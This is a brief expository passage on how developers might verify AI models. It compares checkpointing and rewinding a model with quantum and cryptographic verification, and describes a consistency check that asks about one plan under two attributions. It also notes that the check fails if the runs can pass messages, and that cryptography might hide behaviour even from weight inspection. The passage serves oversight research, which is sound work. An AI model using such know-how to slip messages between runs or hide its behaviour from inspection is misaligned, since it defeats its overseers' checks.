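AI developers also have an advantage over quantum verifiers, because they can save a copy of a model in the middle of a task. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, as Sevilla and Moreno point out. Developers can therefore rewind a model to the saved point, which cryptographers only imagine doing to classical programs in their proofs. For example, developers could ask the model about the same plan twice, once as if the model had written it and once as if a rival had, and look for contradictions. This works only if the first run cannot leave messages for the second.

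Developers can also examine the model's internal workings. But Aaronson warns that in the worst case, cryptography could hide some of a network's behaviour even from someone who can read all its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.
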